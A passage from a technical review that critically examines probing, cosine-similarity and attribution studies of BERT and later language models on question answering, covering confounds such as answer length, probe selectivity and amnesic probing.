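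The paper's highest score, a macro F1 of 90.5 on SubjQA, comes from "CDF-aware" features, named after the cumulative distribution function. For each layer, Muttenthaler and colleagues recorded the distribution of the mean cosine separately for correct and wrong training examples. The new feature is the share of training examples whose mean cosine lies within 0.1 of the test example's. The CDF-aware version calculates this share among the correct examples if the test prediction is correct, and among the wrong examples otherwise.

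Suppose a test example has a mean cosine of 0.3, and 10% of the correct training examples and 30% of the wrong ones lie within 0.1 of that value. The feature is then 0.10 if the prediction is correct and 0.30 if it is wrong. Two examples with identical hidden states but different labels therefore get different features, so the classifier can partly infer the label it is supposed to predict from the feature itself.

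Muttenthaler and colleagues know that these features use the label. They present them as a ceiling and conclude that better approximations might predict mistakes "almost faultlessly". This doesn't follow, because without the label the two shares depend only on the cosine and can't contain any information it lacks. The approximations they tried without the label scored 58.4 and 68.1 on SubjQA when used alone, both below the 69.4 of the raw cosines.

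The paper lacks a more important comparison, with the model's own confidence. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) predicted the errors of a BERT-base model trained on SQuAD 1.1. Half of their test questions came from SQuAD and half from another dataset. Their classifier used the model's five highest softmax probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the predicted answer. By declining to answer when an error seemed likely, the system could answer 56.1% of the questions with 80% accuracy. Without the softmax probabilities, it could answer only 24.6% at the same accuracy.

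Muttenthaler and colleagues justify their approach by saying that confidence scores depend heavily on the dataset. Results from Kamath and colleagues give this some support. When the model's top probability was 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% on other datasets. Still, before we credit the cosines with new information, they should have to predict correctness better than confidence does, or improve the prediction when combined with it. The span head computes its probabilities from the last layer's hidden states, and by the loss argument a confident prediction makes its tokens stand out, so the cosines may largely be an indirect measure of confidence.

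### Answer length and answer type

Similarity could also correlate with correctness because both depend on the kind of answer, such as its length. The pre-BERT model in *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (2016) had an exact match of about 67% on one-token SQuAD answers but only about 30% on answers of more than nine tokens. *Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD* (2018) found that errors become more frequent as answers lengthen to about seven tokens, then slightly less frequent. For Russian questions, *SberQuAD* (2019) reports that F1 is highest for answers of two to four words.

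Part of this is due to the scoring. *FQuAD* (2020), which introduced a French counterpart to SQuAD, found that even people's exact match scores on SQuAD drop quickly as answers get longer, while their F1 scores change much less. There are more ways to be off by a word in a long answer. The thesis describes correct predictions as those with the right start and end positions, so near misses probably count as wrong.

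Length can also affect the mean cosine. Two tokens drawn from a span of n tokens are (n + 1) / 3 positions apart on average, which is 1 for a two-token answer and 2.7 for a seven-token answer. *Lost in Context?* (2022) found that in ELMo, a predecessor of BERT, words become less similar as the distance between their positions grows. It also reports that BERT's position embeddings make words at the same position more similar. The study compared pairs of words in general, not answers, so this evidence is only indirect. Longer answers also have tokens in the middle, and the loss doesn't train the model to make these stand out. A longer answer could therefore have both a lower mean cosine and a lower chance of an exact match, even if the model didn't use similarity to find it.

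The classifier can detect a two-token answer from the standard deviation of its cosines. Such an answer has only one cosine, so the standard deviation is zero at every layer, however the hidden states are arranged.

The type of answer raises a similar problem. *A Fully Attention-Based Information Retriever* (2018) found that the type of question strongly predicts performance on SQuAD, with its model doing best on "when" questions and considerably worse on "how" and "why" questions. Answers to "when" questions are often dates such as "12 June 1998", whose numbers and month probably have similar word embeddings, while answers to "why" questions are often clauses that mix nouns, verbs and function words. The tokens of a date could therefore have a higher mean cosine similarity than those of a clause, whether or not the model found the answer.

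The lower layers provide a partial check, because similarity that comes from the words themselves should already be present there. On SubjQA, the difference in layers 1 to 3 is negative, so similar words can't easily explain the positive difference in the upper layers. On SQuAD, the early differences are positive and about a quarter to a third as large as those in the top layers, so answer type could account for some of the effect. The check is less useful for answer length, because the contrast between the ends and the middle of an answer may develop only in the upper layers.

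Length may matter less than this. When Kamath and colleagues removed the predicted answer's length from their classifier, the share of questions it could answer fell only from 56.1% to 55.7%. But their classifier still had the softmax probabilities, which Muttenthaler and colleagues' classifier did not. The simplest way to settle the question would be to compare correct and wrong predictions whose answers have the same length and type, which neither the paper nor the thesis does.

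*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter design to models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. Across questions, surface features predicted correctness about as well as hidden states did. But a signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question, which rules out differences between questions as the explanation. One could similarly compare BERT's two highest-scoring spans for each question.

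### Correctness signals in later models

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) looks for signs of correctness in large models that generate their answers. It trains probes on the hidden states of the exact answer tokens within a longer response. It treats the first and last answer tokens separately, so it can include one-token answers.

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, tested which parts of the input a detector of answer correctness needs. They gave Qwen3.5-9B questions from several datasets, including HotpotQA, and trained a detector on signals including the model's hidden states, output probabilities and attention. When the input included a context, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the kinds of question it was trained on. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly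 chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

When Liu and colleagues removed the answer tokens and retrained the detector, AUROC fell by about 0.02. Removing the question or the context lowered it by at most 0.006. They conclude that the signal concentrates in the answer. The answer tokens do matter most, but the drop is so small that most of the same information must also be available elsewhere. Unlike Muttenthaler and colleagues on SQuAD, Liu and colleagues found that internal signals clearly beat surface features. Classifiers given only the text did worse on every dataset, especially on the hardest unfamiliar ones.

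A signal that predicts whether an answer is correct may still reflect the model's judgement of that answer. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models with up to 14 billion parameters answer questions about mathematics and films, then asked each model whether its answer was correct. Lu recorded the hidden state at the last answer token, before the model received the second question, and found the direction that separates correct from wrong answers on average.

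Correctness and the model's judgement usually agree, so Lu looked at cases where they conflict. Lu applied the direction found in one subject to the other, which gave eight comparisons across the four models. In all eight, wrong answers that the model judged correct tended to score higher than correct answers that it judged wrong. A related analysis, which separated the influence of correctness from that of judgement, gave the same result after controlling for the length and likelihood of the response. These cases come from a set selected for the model's confidence in its judgement, so they don't show how often a detector based on this direction fails in ordinary use. The results fit the loss argument for BERT, where the hidden states separate whichever answer the model favours.

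### Multiple-choice questions

If separation is part of how models answer questions, it should also appear in models with a different design. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for it in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and Qwen3-8B, which has 36. Both process text from left to right, as GPT-2 does. The models had to reply with the letter of one of four options, A to D. The plots combine hidden states from many questions to show whether correct options differ from incorrect ones in general, whereas van Aken and colleagues' plots show the tokens of a single input.

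In one artificial task, the prompt stated, for example, that "this object is white", asked for the object's colour and listed four colours. In the PCA plots, correct and incorrect options separated clearly in some layers, both at the option's own tokens and at the line break after it. In the other task, ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions, the separation was weaker and appeared only in certain layers.

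Wong and colleagues point out that the correct colour is the only option that already occurs in the question, so the clear separation in the plots for the colour task may reflect repetition instead of correctness. The same concern applies to the SQuAD example about detention.

They therefore trained probes on the science questions to recognise the correct option from the hidden state at the line break. The probes improved with depth and still worked well in the last layers, where the PCA plots no longer showed the separation. Without retraining, they also identified the correct option every time on the colour task across the middle and late layers. The models thus encode something about correctness that is more general than repetition. PCA plots may not show it because they display only the directions with the most variance.

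Wong and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They ran each model on pairs of prompts that differed in which letter belonged to the correct option. From one run to the other, they copied only the component of the hidden state along the probe's direction at an option's line break. Their measure is 0 if the copying has no effect on the score of the original answer and 1 if it restores that score completely.

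When they copied the number between options with the same letter, the effect was 0.87 in Llama and 0.45 in Qwen, but it was close to zero in both models when they copied it between options with the same content. We would expect this if the number marks an option as correct, because options with the same content would already have nearly the same value.

A further probe could identify the correct option from the hidden state at the line break after the last of the four options. Copying that information at the line break had almost no effect on the model's answer, and copying it had a strong effect only at the final token before the answer letter. Both models are small by current standards, and Wong and colleagues used only one prompt format. Within those limits, the correct option can be easy to read from a hidden state at a position where changing that information barely affects the answer.

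## Information that a probe can recover at each layer

Each plot shows only one question, but a probe gives a score for a whole test set at every layer. Van Aken and colleagues therefore trained probes on the models they had plotted and present the scores as support for the four phases. Wong and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because a probe can recover information that barely affects the answer.

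### How edge probing works

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, introduced the type of probe that van Aken and colleagues used, called edge probing. The task is always to label one or two marked stretches of text. In coreference, for example, the stretches might be "Obama" and "the former president", and the label is "true" if they refer to the same person. The procedure has four steps:

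1. BERT processes the text with its weights frozen, and the researchers save the hidden states of one layer.
2. The probe keeps only the hidden states of the marked tokens. It pools them into one vector per stretch by taking a weighted average, with weights that depend on learned parameters.
3. A two-layer classifier takes this vector, or both vectors joined end to end, and computes a probability for each label.
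4. Training adjusts only the pooling and the classifier. The score comes from examples that were not in the training data.

The probe receives only the hidden states of the marked tokens, so any information it recovers about the rest of the text must already be in those states. The original study also trained the probe on word embeddings alone, to find out how much it could recover from the words without context.

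That study gave the probe several layers at once, either the top layer joined to the embeddings or a learned mixture of all layers. Van Aken and colleagues instead trained a separate probe on each layer's output. They report macro F1 and compare each fine-tuned model with a BERT model of the same size that was not fine-tuned. They don't describe a baseline that uses only the words.

### Five probes on three models

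Three of the five probes come from the original study. They label named entities (18 categories, such as organizations), coreference, and relations between two entities, such as cause and effect. Their sentences come from general language collections and have no question attached. Van Aken and colleagues added a probe for the type of a question, such as whether it asks for a location or a number, and one for whether a sentence is a supporting fact for a given question. They published the layer scores only as curves, which show the following:

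| Probe | SQuAD model (12 layers) | bAbI model (12 layers) | HotpotQA model (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities, coreference | Almost the same as without fine-tuning | Almost the same | Similar, but worse in the last layers |
| Relations | Almost the same | Almost the same | Mostly similar |
| Question type | Better from layer 5 (counting from 0) | Worse | No better |
| Supporting facts | Improves with depth | Improves with depth | Little better than without fine-tuning |

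It makes sense that fine-tuning on SQuAD made question type easier to recover, since a "where" question needs a place as its answer. In bAbI, the sentence patterns reveal the possible answers, so the model has little need for the question type. A probe could already recover question types from fairly early layers of BERT-large without fine-tuning, which may be why fine-tuning on HotpotQA did not improve the result.

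The supporting-fact scores are the most important evidence for the four phases, but on SQuAD they have a simpler explanation. The supporting fact in SQuAD is the sentence containing the answer, and the answer's first and last tokens stand out in the model's top layers. The probe's pooling step can learn to give such tokens most of the weight, so the probe could identify the right sentence by detecting the answer in it, even if the model never selected a sentence as a separate step. Leaving the answer tokens out of the pooling would help to distinguish the two explanations.

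On HotpotQA, this shortcut would miss any supporting fact that doesn't contain the answer. The probe did badly on this dataset, and in the first five layers it gave every sentence the more common label. Van Aken and colleagues note that this still yields a decent accuracy. With two labels, however, a probe that always picks the same one has a macro F1 below 0.5, however unequal the classes are. A macro F1 curve that starts just under 0.5 therefore shows that the probe recovered no information about the supporting facts in the earliest layers.

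A failed probe is weak evidence for van Aken and colleagues' conclusion that the model cannot identify the supporting facts. Tenney and colleagues warn in their study of the classical pipeline that a probe can miss a pattern that is present. The model's answers are stronger evidence, because they were much better when the context contained only supporting facts. Irrelevant text hurts the model, though a shorter context may also help because it offers fewer wrong spans to choose from.

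### The order of linguistic tasks

In van Aken and colleagues' probes, named entities become readable first, while coreference and relations peak in later layers. Tenney and colleagues had found a similar progression from simple to complex tasks in BERT without fine-tuning, but they measured it differently. A probe on a single layer can't show where the model first has enough information, because the information may be spread over several layers. They therefore trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. The gain from layer ℓ is

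Δ_ℓ = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ−1

and the "expected layer" for a task is the average layer, weighted by these gains:

Σ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

Suppose the scores are 70 with the embeddings alone, then 85, 90, 90 and 95 as four layers become available. The gains are 15, 5, 0 and 5, so the expected layer is (15 + 10 + 0 + 20) / 25 = 1.8. Most of the examples that need context can be solved with the first two layers, but some need the fourth.

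In the 24-layer BERT-large, probing scores for many tasks improved most in layers 1 to 7, where surface cues are enough to classify most examples. When a probe could combine all layers freely, it put most weight on layers 9 to 20. Both measures give roughly the same order of tasks but place them at quite different depths, so a claim that BERT resolves coreference at a particular layer means little unless it specifies the measure.

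Van Aken and colleagues' finding about the order therefore holds as an average, but it is not independent confirmation, because they probed descendants of the same pre-trained models with tasks from the same collections. The sentence "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs" is one exception to the average order. Probes of BERT-base's hidden states first classified Toronto as a city. They classified it as an organization, the sports team, only after they had identified it as the one being "smoked".

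### What fine-tuning changes

Van Aken and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning has little effect on BERT's general language abilities. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues tested this on BERT-base in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), using eight edge-probing tasks and two baselines. The table gives micro F1, which counts every decision equally, for four of the tasks.

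| Task | Before fine-tuning | After SQuAD | Word embeddings only | BERT with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 96.2 | 95.2 | 89.6 | 86.2 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | 94.9 | 89.9 | 89.6 |
| Relations | 79.5 | 79.1 | 58.8 | 39.0 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 92.9 | 90.0 | 79.3 | 77.8 |

Merchant and colleagues call the changes small and comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, which is about 0.7 points. That is true of the first three tasks, but the drop for semantic roles is four times as large. On coreference, the hidden states score 5.8 points above the word-embedding baseline, and fine-tuning removes 0.8 points of this gain, or about 14%. It removes 21% of the gain for semantic roles and 2% for relations.

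Probe scores can also stay flat because the test is insensitive. Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021), in *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, looked for a case in which fine-tuning should clearly improve one skill. They used Quoref, whose questions are meant to require coreference, or working out what words such as "he" refer to. A fully fine-tuned BERT-base reached an F1 of 69.5, compared with 10.2 when they froze BERT and trained only the question-answering layers on top. Yet the coreference probe scored 83.1 on the fully fine-tuned model and 81.7 on the frozen one, a difference within the variation between runs.

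They blame the probing data. A simple lookup method, which repeats the label of any example it has seen in training and otherwise guesses according to how common each label is, scored 78.1 on the coreference test. BERT scored 81.2, which leaves little room for an improvement to show. On only the pairs that do refer to the same thing, the best fine-tuned model scored 13.3 points higher than ordinary BERT, and the worst scored 14.7 points lower. This only partly supports their explanation, because they had first divided the examples by whether the lookup method could solve them, and the changes were larger in the examples it could solve. The expected pattern appeared when they divided the data again by label.

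Their criticism also applies to van Aken and colleagues, who used the same coreference data, but the use of macro F1 partly addresses it. About 78% of the pairs don't refer to the same thing, and a probe that always answered "no" would get a low macro F1 score. However, a probe could still score well by memorising examples.

The measured effect of fine-tuning also depends on the input text. Merchant and colleagues compared BERT's hidden states before and after fine-tuning without using a probe. They calculated the cosine similarity of every pair among 5,000 tokens in each model, then correlated the two sets of similarities. On Wikipedia sentences, the SQuAD model stayed close to the original through layer 7 of 12 and then diverged steeply. On SQuAD inputs, it diverged much more. SQuAD's paragraphs also come from Wikipedia, so the most obvious difference is the added question. The general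 language probes use sentences without questions and may therefore miss much of what fine-tuning does.

Freezing experiments point to the same layers. When Merchant and colleagues let only the top three layers or fewer change during fine-tuning, performance on SQuAD fell significantly. Van Aken and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds in a narrower form. Most general language information can still be recovered after fine-tuning, at least from text without a question, but the upper layers change considerably.

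### Probing for the answer itself

None of the five probes tests whether a token belongs to the answer. A direct test would be to freeze a fine-tuned model and train a new span head on each layer. In BERT-base, such a head has only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, so it could do little computation of its own. Its F1 at each layer would show how early the answer can be recovered, and heads trained the same way on BERT without fine-tuning would provide the baseline.

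One point of that baseline comes from Ray Choudhury and colleagues, whose frozen BERT model scored an F1 of 10.2 on Quoref. The top layer of BERT before fine-tuning thus contains very little that a small question-answering head can use to find the answer. On their other datasets, freezing BERT cut performance by 50–70%. Fine-tuning must therefore create most of the answer information that the head uses, even though the results of general language probes barely change.

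Merchant and colleagues come close to testing the lower layers directly. They removed the layers of BERT-base above a chosen depth and fine-tuned the rest on SQuAD. With five layers, the model performed about as well as the full model, whose F1 was 89.2. This shows what five layers can learn when the span head sits directly above them, whereas in the full model it sits above layer 12.

Research on early exit suggests that this difference matters. An early-exit model has an output classifier after each layer and stops as soon as one is confident enough, which saves computation. *CascadeBERT* (2020) compared such exits in a full BERT against complete smaller models at judging sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The complete models were clearly more accurate, especially when the exits were at shallow layers. So a span head reading the fifth layer of a full model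 would probably find the answer less accurately than Merchant and colleagues' shortened models did.

These exits label a whole text rather than marking a span. In *ACL* (2026), for instance, each exit predicts from the CLS token. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) describes a variant that freezes the model and trains only the exits. Using a span head as the exit would make this variant the missing answer probe.

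Merchant and colleagues' result suggests that five layers can find the answer nearly as well as twelve. The answer's separation at layer 11 (counting from 0), in the last of the four phases, therefore doesn't show that the task needs twelve layers of processing.

### What the probe contributes

A probe can score well by learning the task itself, using the hidden states mainly to identify the words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random label. Every occurrence of "cat", for example, might have label 17. A probe can solve the control task only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined "selectivity" as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

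They tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a predecessor of BERT:

| Probe | ELMo layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task. Van Aken and colleagues' two-layer classifier may be able to memorise to a similar degree. ELMo's layer 1 has higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity, which is more worrying for layer-wise studies because a small difference between two layers may only reflect how easily a probe can identify the words. Hewitt and Liang showed this for ELMo, so it doesn't show that any particular BERT curve is wrong, but van Aken and colleagues ran no control task that could rule it out.

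For supporting facts, random labels would be less useful. Few sentences occur in both the training and the test data, so a probe that memorised them would gain nothing on new examples. A better baseline is a method that uses only the text. For example, Poliakov and Shvai (2026), in *Probe, Don't Prompt*, trained a probe on the hidden states of small language models to identify which news sources a query requires, and compared it with a plain search for the sources' names. The probe was right for 90.9% of queries and the search for 88.0%. For queries that require at least one source, the figures were 90.6% and 90.8%, so the probe had no advantage in recognising the sources. The best layers were among the first four, as one would expect when the query nearly always names the sources.

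The corresponding baseline for SQuAD would pick the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested a shortcut that picks a sentence this way, then chooses a name or other entity of the expected type from it. The shortcut produced the exact answer to at least 21% of SQuAD questions. Word overlap must therefore find the right sentence for at least about 21% of questions, and probably many more, since the second step can also fail. Without this baseline, it is unclear how much of the supporting-fact score in the lower layers reflects more than word matching.

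Newer answer probes include some of these checks. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe at each layer to recover the correct multiple-choice option before the model had answered. On science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B peaked 69 percentage points above the accuracy of always choosing the most common option. On logic and mathematics questions, the probes for a Llama and an OLMo model peaked at only 29–34%, against baselines of 24% and 28%. Wang and colleagues conclude only that this probe can't reliably recover the information from the token they probed with the prompt they used, not that the information is absent. The failed HotpotQA probe doesn't show that the information is absent either.

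### From encoded to used

If a model uses some information, removing it should change the model's output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test. They trained a linear probe, removed the part of each hidden state that lies along the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no new linear probe did noticeably better than guessing. For a single direction w, the removal is

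h̃ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

They then checked how well BERT-base still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for the top layer, where word prediction accuracy was about 94% before any directions were removed.

| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
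|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could tell fairly reliably from the top layer where phrases start, but removing that information did not make word prediction worse. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property harmed word prediction, though six is too few to estimate a correlation well.

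The method removes only information that a linear probe can find, and it may also remove other information that correlates with the target. It can remove a large part of the hidden state, such as 264 of 768 directions for part of speech. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original removal method with two newer ones. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than the original method, but this did not happen with the newer methods. The exact size of the effects is therefore uncertain, but more precise removal makes the test more useful.

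The test's results on lower layers also count against the idea that specific layers solve specific problems. When BERT had the complete text, a probe could recover the part of speech from every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing that information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12 (counting from 1). When BERT had to predict a hidden word, layer 3 was among the layers where removal did the most damage. The layer where information is easiest to read isn't necessarily the one where it matters most, and the important layer can change with the task. Van Aken and colleagues' suggestion that BERT is modular therefore needs evidence about where information matters, which their probes don't measure.

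Fine-tuning on SQuAD makes question type easier for a probe to recover from layer 5 onwards. This shows that the model encodes question type, but whether it uses that information to choose an answer is an open question. One could test this by removing the question-type directions at layer 5 and checking whether the model starts to answer "where" questions with dates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts removal with activation patching, which copies hidden states from one input to another to test whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. Wong and colleagues used patching in their multiple-choice experiments, and DiffMask masks hidden states in question-answering models to find out which tokens the prediction depends on.

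Models that generate their own answers can also encode information that they fail to use. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave models including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B either 30 documents and a question, or 100 pairs of random codes and the first code of one pair. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the last token of the input to predict the position of the relevant document or pair. For the code pairs, the best layer's probe was almost always right, even when the model gave a wrong answer. For the documents, the best probe's accuracy was also consistently higher than the model's.

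Lu and colleagues say that models "know but don't tell", which goes further than their evidence. The probe chooses one of 30 or 100 positions after training on that exact task, whereas the model has to write out the answer. Probe accuracy and model accuracy therefore measure different things, as Lu and colleagues partly acknowledge. They also found that the model answered correctly less often when the layer where the probe was most accurate came later. The model may have too few layers left to use information that appears late, but longer inputs or harder positions could cause both the later peak and the lower accuracy. Lu and colleagues did not alter the hidden states to test these explanations.

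A BERT model with a span head answers a question by selecting a position in the text. At the last layer, the head is a linear probe for that position, and the model uses the information that the head recovers. In lower layers, a probe can still recover information that the model doesn't use.

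## Tokens the prediction depends on at each layer

A cluster plot compares hidden states with each other, while attribution measures how much an input token or hidden state contributes to a particular output, such as the probability of the predicted answer span. The two can give different results. In the last plot for the question about Emily, "cats" lies apart from all other tokens, although the answer depends on the word "wolf".

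Three studies from 2019 and 2020 each applied a different attribution method to BERT's layers. Their results partly match the cluster plots, but some of the matches result from how the methods and the model work.

### Integrated gradients

The simplest attribution score is the gradient, the change in the output per unit of change in an input. It fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, as if x had no effect.

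Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for missing information. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the difference between the two:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

With a baseline of 0, x now gets a score of 1. In general, the scores of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend checking that it does.

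A two-token example shows how the attribution scores behave when there are two candidate answers. Suppose the final hidden states of "eight" and "four" are the single numbers 5 and 3, which are also their start scores. The softmax gives "eight" a start probability of 0.88, compared with 0.50 if both states were at a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns +0.95 to "eight" and −0.57 to "four", which add up to the difference of 0.38. The attribution score for "four" is negative because raising its start score makes "eight" less probable.

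### Importance of context words

Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD and on the SelfRC part of DuoRC, reaching F1 scores of 88.7 and 54.8. At each layer, they attributed the predicted start and end of the answer to the incoming hidden states, using 50 points on the line from a baseline of zeros to those states. This gave each context word a vector of 768 scores, one per coordinate. They calculated each word's share of the importance by dividing the length of its vector by the sum of the lengths for all context words.

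Taking the length discards the sign, so in the two-token example "four" would get 37% of the importance even though it counts against the answer. The study also scores only context words, so its figures for "question words" cover words from the question that reappear in the context, not the tokens of the question itself.

To find which part of the scores distinguishes the layers, Ramnath and colleagues first compared layers in pairs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. On SQuAD, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.72 when they kept only each layer's two most important words, and from 0.09 to 0.26 when they removed those two words. They conclude that a layer's most important words reflect its function. However, replacing one word changes a two-word distribution much more than a distribution over a hundred or more words, so the comparison is biased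 towards this conclusion.

They then sorted the five most important words at each layer into categories. The table gives the first and last layers, counting from 0. "Nearby words" are those within a window of five around the answer. The answer words appear to be those in the predicted span.

| Share of the top five words | SQuAD, layer 0 | SQuAD, layer 11 | DuoRC, layer 0 | DuoRC, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
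| Answer words | 27.0% | 34.6% | 35.1% | 44.4% |
| Question words found in the context | 22.9% | 12.0% | 17.9% | 6.0% |
| Nearby words | 9.5% | 13.7% | 27.5% | 33.7% |

Ramnath and colleagues infer that the early layers relate the question to the context, while the later ones focus on the answer and its surroundings. The changes are modest and uneven. On SQuAD, the top five words include an average of 1.3 answer words at layer 0 and 1.7 at layer 11, while the share of question words jumps from 12.3% at layer 7 to 18.9% at layer 8, then drops to 10.2%. On DuoRC, the share of nearby words halves between layers 7 and 10 and doubles again at layer 11, which doesn't fit a growing role for the answer's surroundings.

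The rise in answer words may simply reflect the model's architecture. The span head scores each token from its own hidden state, which the residual connections carry up from the bottom of the model, so we should expect answer tokens to be important at every layer. Other context words can influence the answer's hidden state only through self-attention in the remaining layers. Twelve layers remain at layer 0 but only one at layer 11, so the answer's share should tend to grow with depth regardless of what the layers compute. One could measure how much of the rise this explains by attributing the start score of an arbitrary context token in the same way.

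One of their examples asks why the football club Polonia was relegated in 2013. The answer is "disastrous financial situation", and the model predicts the positions of the answer's first and last words. They report that these two words, "disastrous" and "situation", scored highly in all six layers they show, the first three and the last three. In the first three layers, "relegated", "because" and "Polonia" also scored highly.

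### "Eight" and "four"

Ramnath and colleagues also made t-SNE plots for the SQuAD question "How many appearances have the Broncos made in the super bowl?" In the context, the Broncos are one of four teams with eight appearances, so the sentence containing the correct answer, "eight", also contains another number, "four", that could be mistaken for it.

At layer 0, similar words are close together, including team names, function words and the numbers "four" and "eight". By layer 4, the question, the answer and the context have mixed. In layers 9 to 11, "eight" has separated from most other words, and the question words have moved away from the answer. This sequence is much like the one van Aken and colleagues described. But "four" stays very close to "eight" in all 12 layers, and the model still answers correctly. Ramnath and colleagues could not find a layer where the two numbers become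 distinct.

By the loss argument, a modest gap between the two candidates' start scores is enough for the span head, and a plot may not show a gap that small. The plot correctly shows the two candidates separating from the rest of the text, but not which one the model predicts.

They next looked at all "how many" and "how much" questions, 799 in SQuAD and 310 in DuoRC. For each layer, they divided the number of numerical words in the top five by the number in the whole context. On SQuAD, this ratio rises from 5.6% at layer 0 to 17.7% at layer 10, then falls to 15.5% at layer 11. On DuoRC, it rises from 12.9% at layer 0 to 22.6% at layer 11. They interpret this as growing attention to confusing words and find it puzzling that the model still gets 87.35% of these SQuAD questions exactly right. On DuoRC, it gets 53.5% exactly right. On both datasets, the model is also more confident on these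 questions when the context contains several numbers than on other kinds of question.

The answer to these questions is usually a number, and Ramnath and colleagues don't mention excluding it from the count. If a context contains six numbers and the answer enters the top five, the ratio rises by 17 percentage points without any confusing word becoming more important. Competing numbers probably gain importance too. In the Broncos example, "four" and "second" scored highly in the later layers. But in a softmax, a strong competitor affects the answer's probability, and an unsigned score counts that effect as importance. "Four" can therefore score highly even when the model's answer is correct and confident.

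### DeepLIFT applied to attention

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which also compares an input with a reference but needs only one backward pass through the network. Where a nonlinear function f turns z into f(z), DeepLIFT replaces the gradient with the average slope between the reference value z̄ and the actual value:

(f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

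In *Whatcha lookin' at?*, a university seminar report, Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019) applied DeepLIFT to the attention layers of a BERT-base model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, using the most probable start and end tokens as targets. They present one question, "when did beyonce start becoming popular?", which the model correctly answered "late 1990s".

In the first layers, the separator tokens scored highest, followed by punctuation and then certain words. The word "beyonce" scored highly up to layer 4 of 12 (counting from 1) and again in the last layers, but not at all in between. At the output, only the predicted answer had a high score. Arkhangelskaia and Dutta suggest that the model first looks for keywords from the question, then searches for the answer, and finally checks the answer against the keywords. A single example can't establish such a sequence, and the high score at the output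 follows from the choice of target. They also announce a cluster analysis of the scores but don't present one.

There is a further problem with applying DeepLIFT to attention. Arkhangelskaia and Dutta justify their choice by citing Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, who found that DeepLIFT is usually a good approximation of integrated gradients. But the same paper reports that it fails in networks that multiply two signals. One of its examples is the function

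h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For inputs of 2 and 1 and a reference of zero, the output rises from 0 to 1, but DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 1. The total is 2, twice the actual change.

Self-attention multiplies signals twice, first queries by keys and then attention weights by values. Arkhangelskaia and Dutta adapted DeepLIFT's algorithm to BERT, but they don't give their rule for products or their reference input, so readers can't tell whether the scores add up to the change in the output. They also call the scores "attention", although a negative score means a token counts against the prediction, not that the model attends to it less.

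### DiffMask

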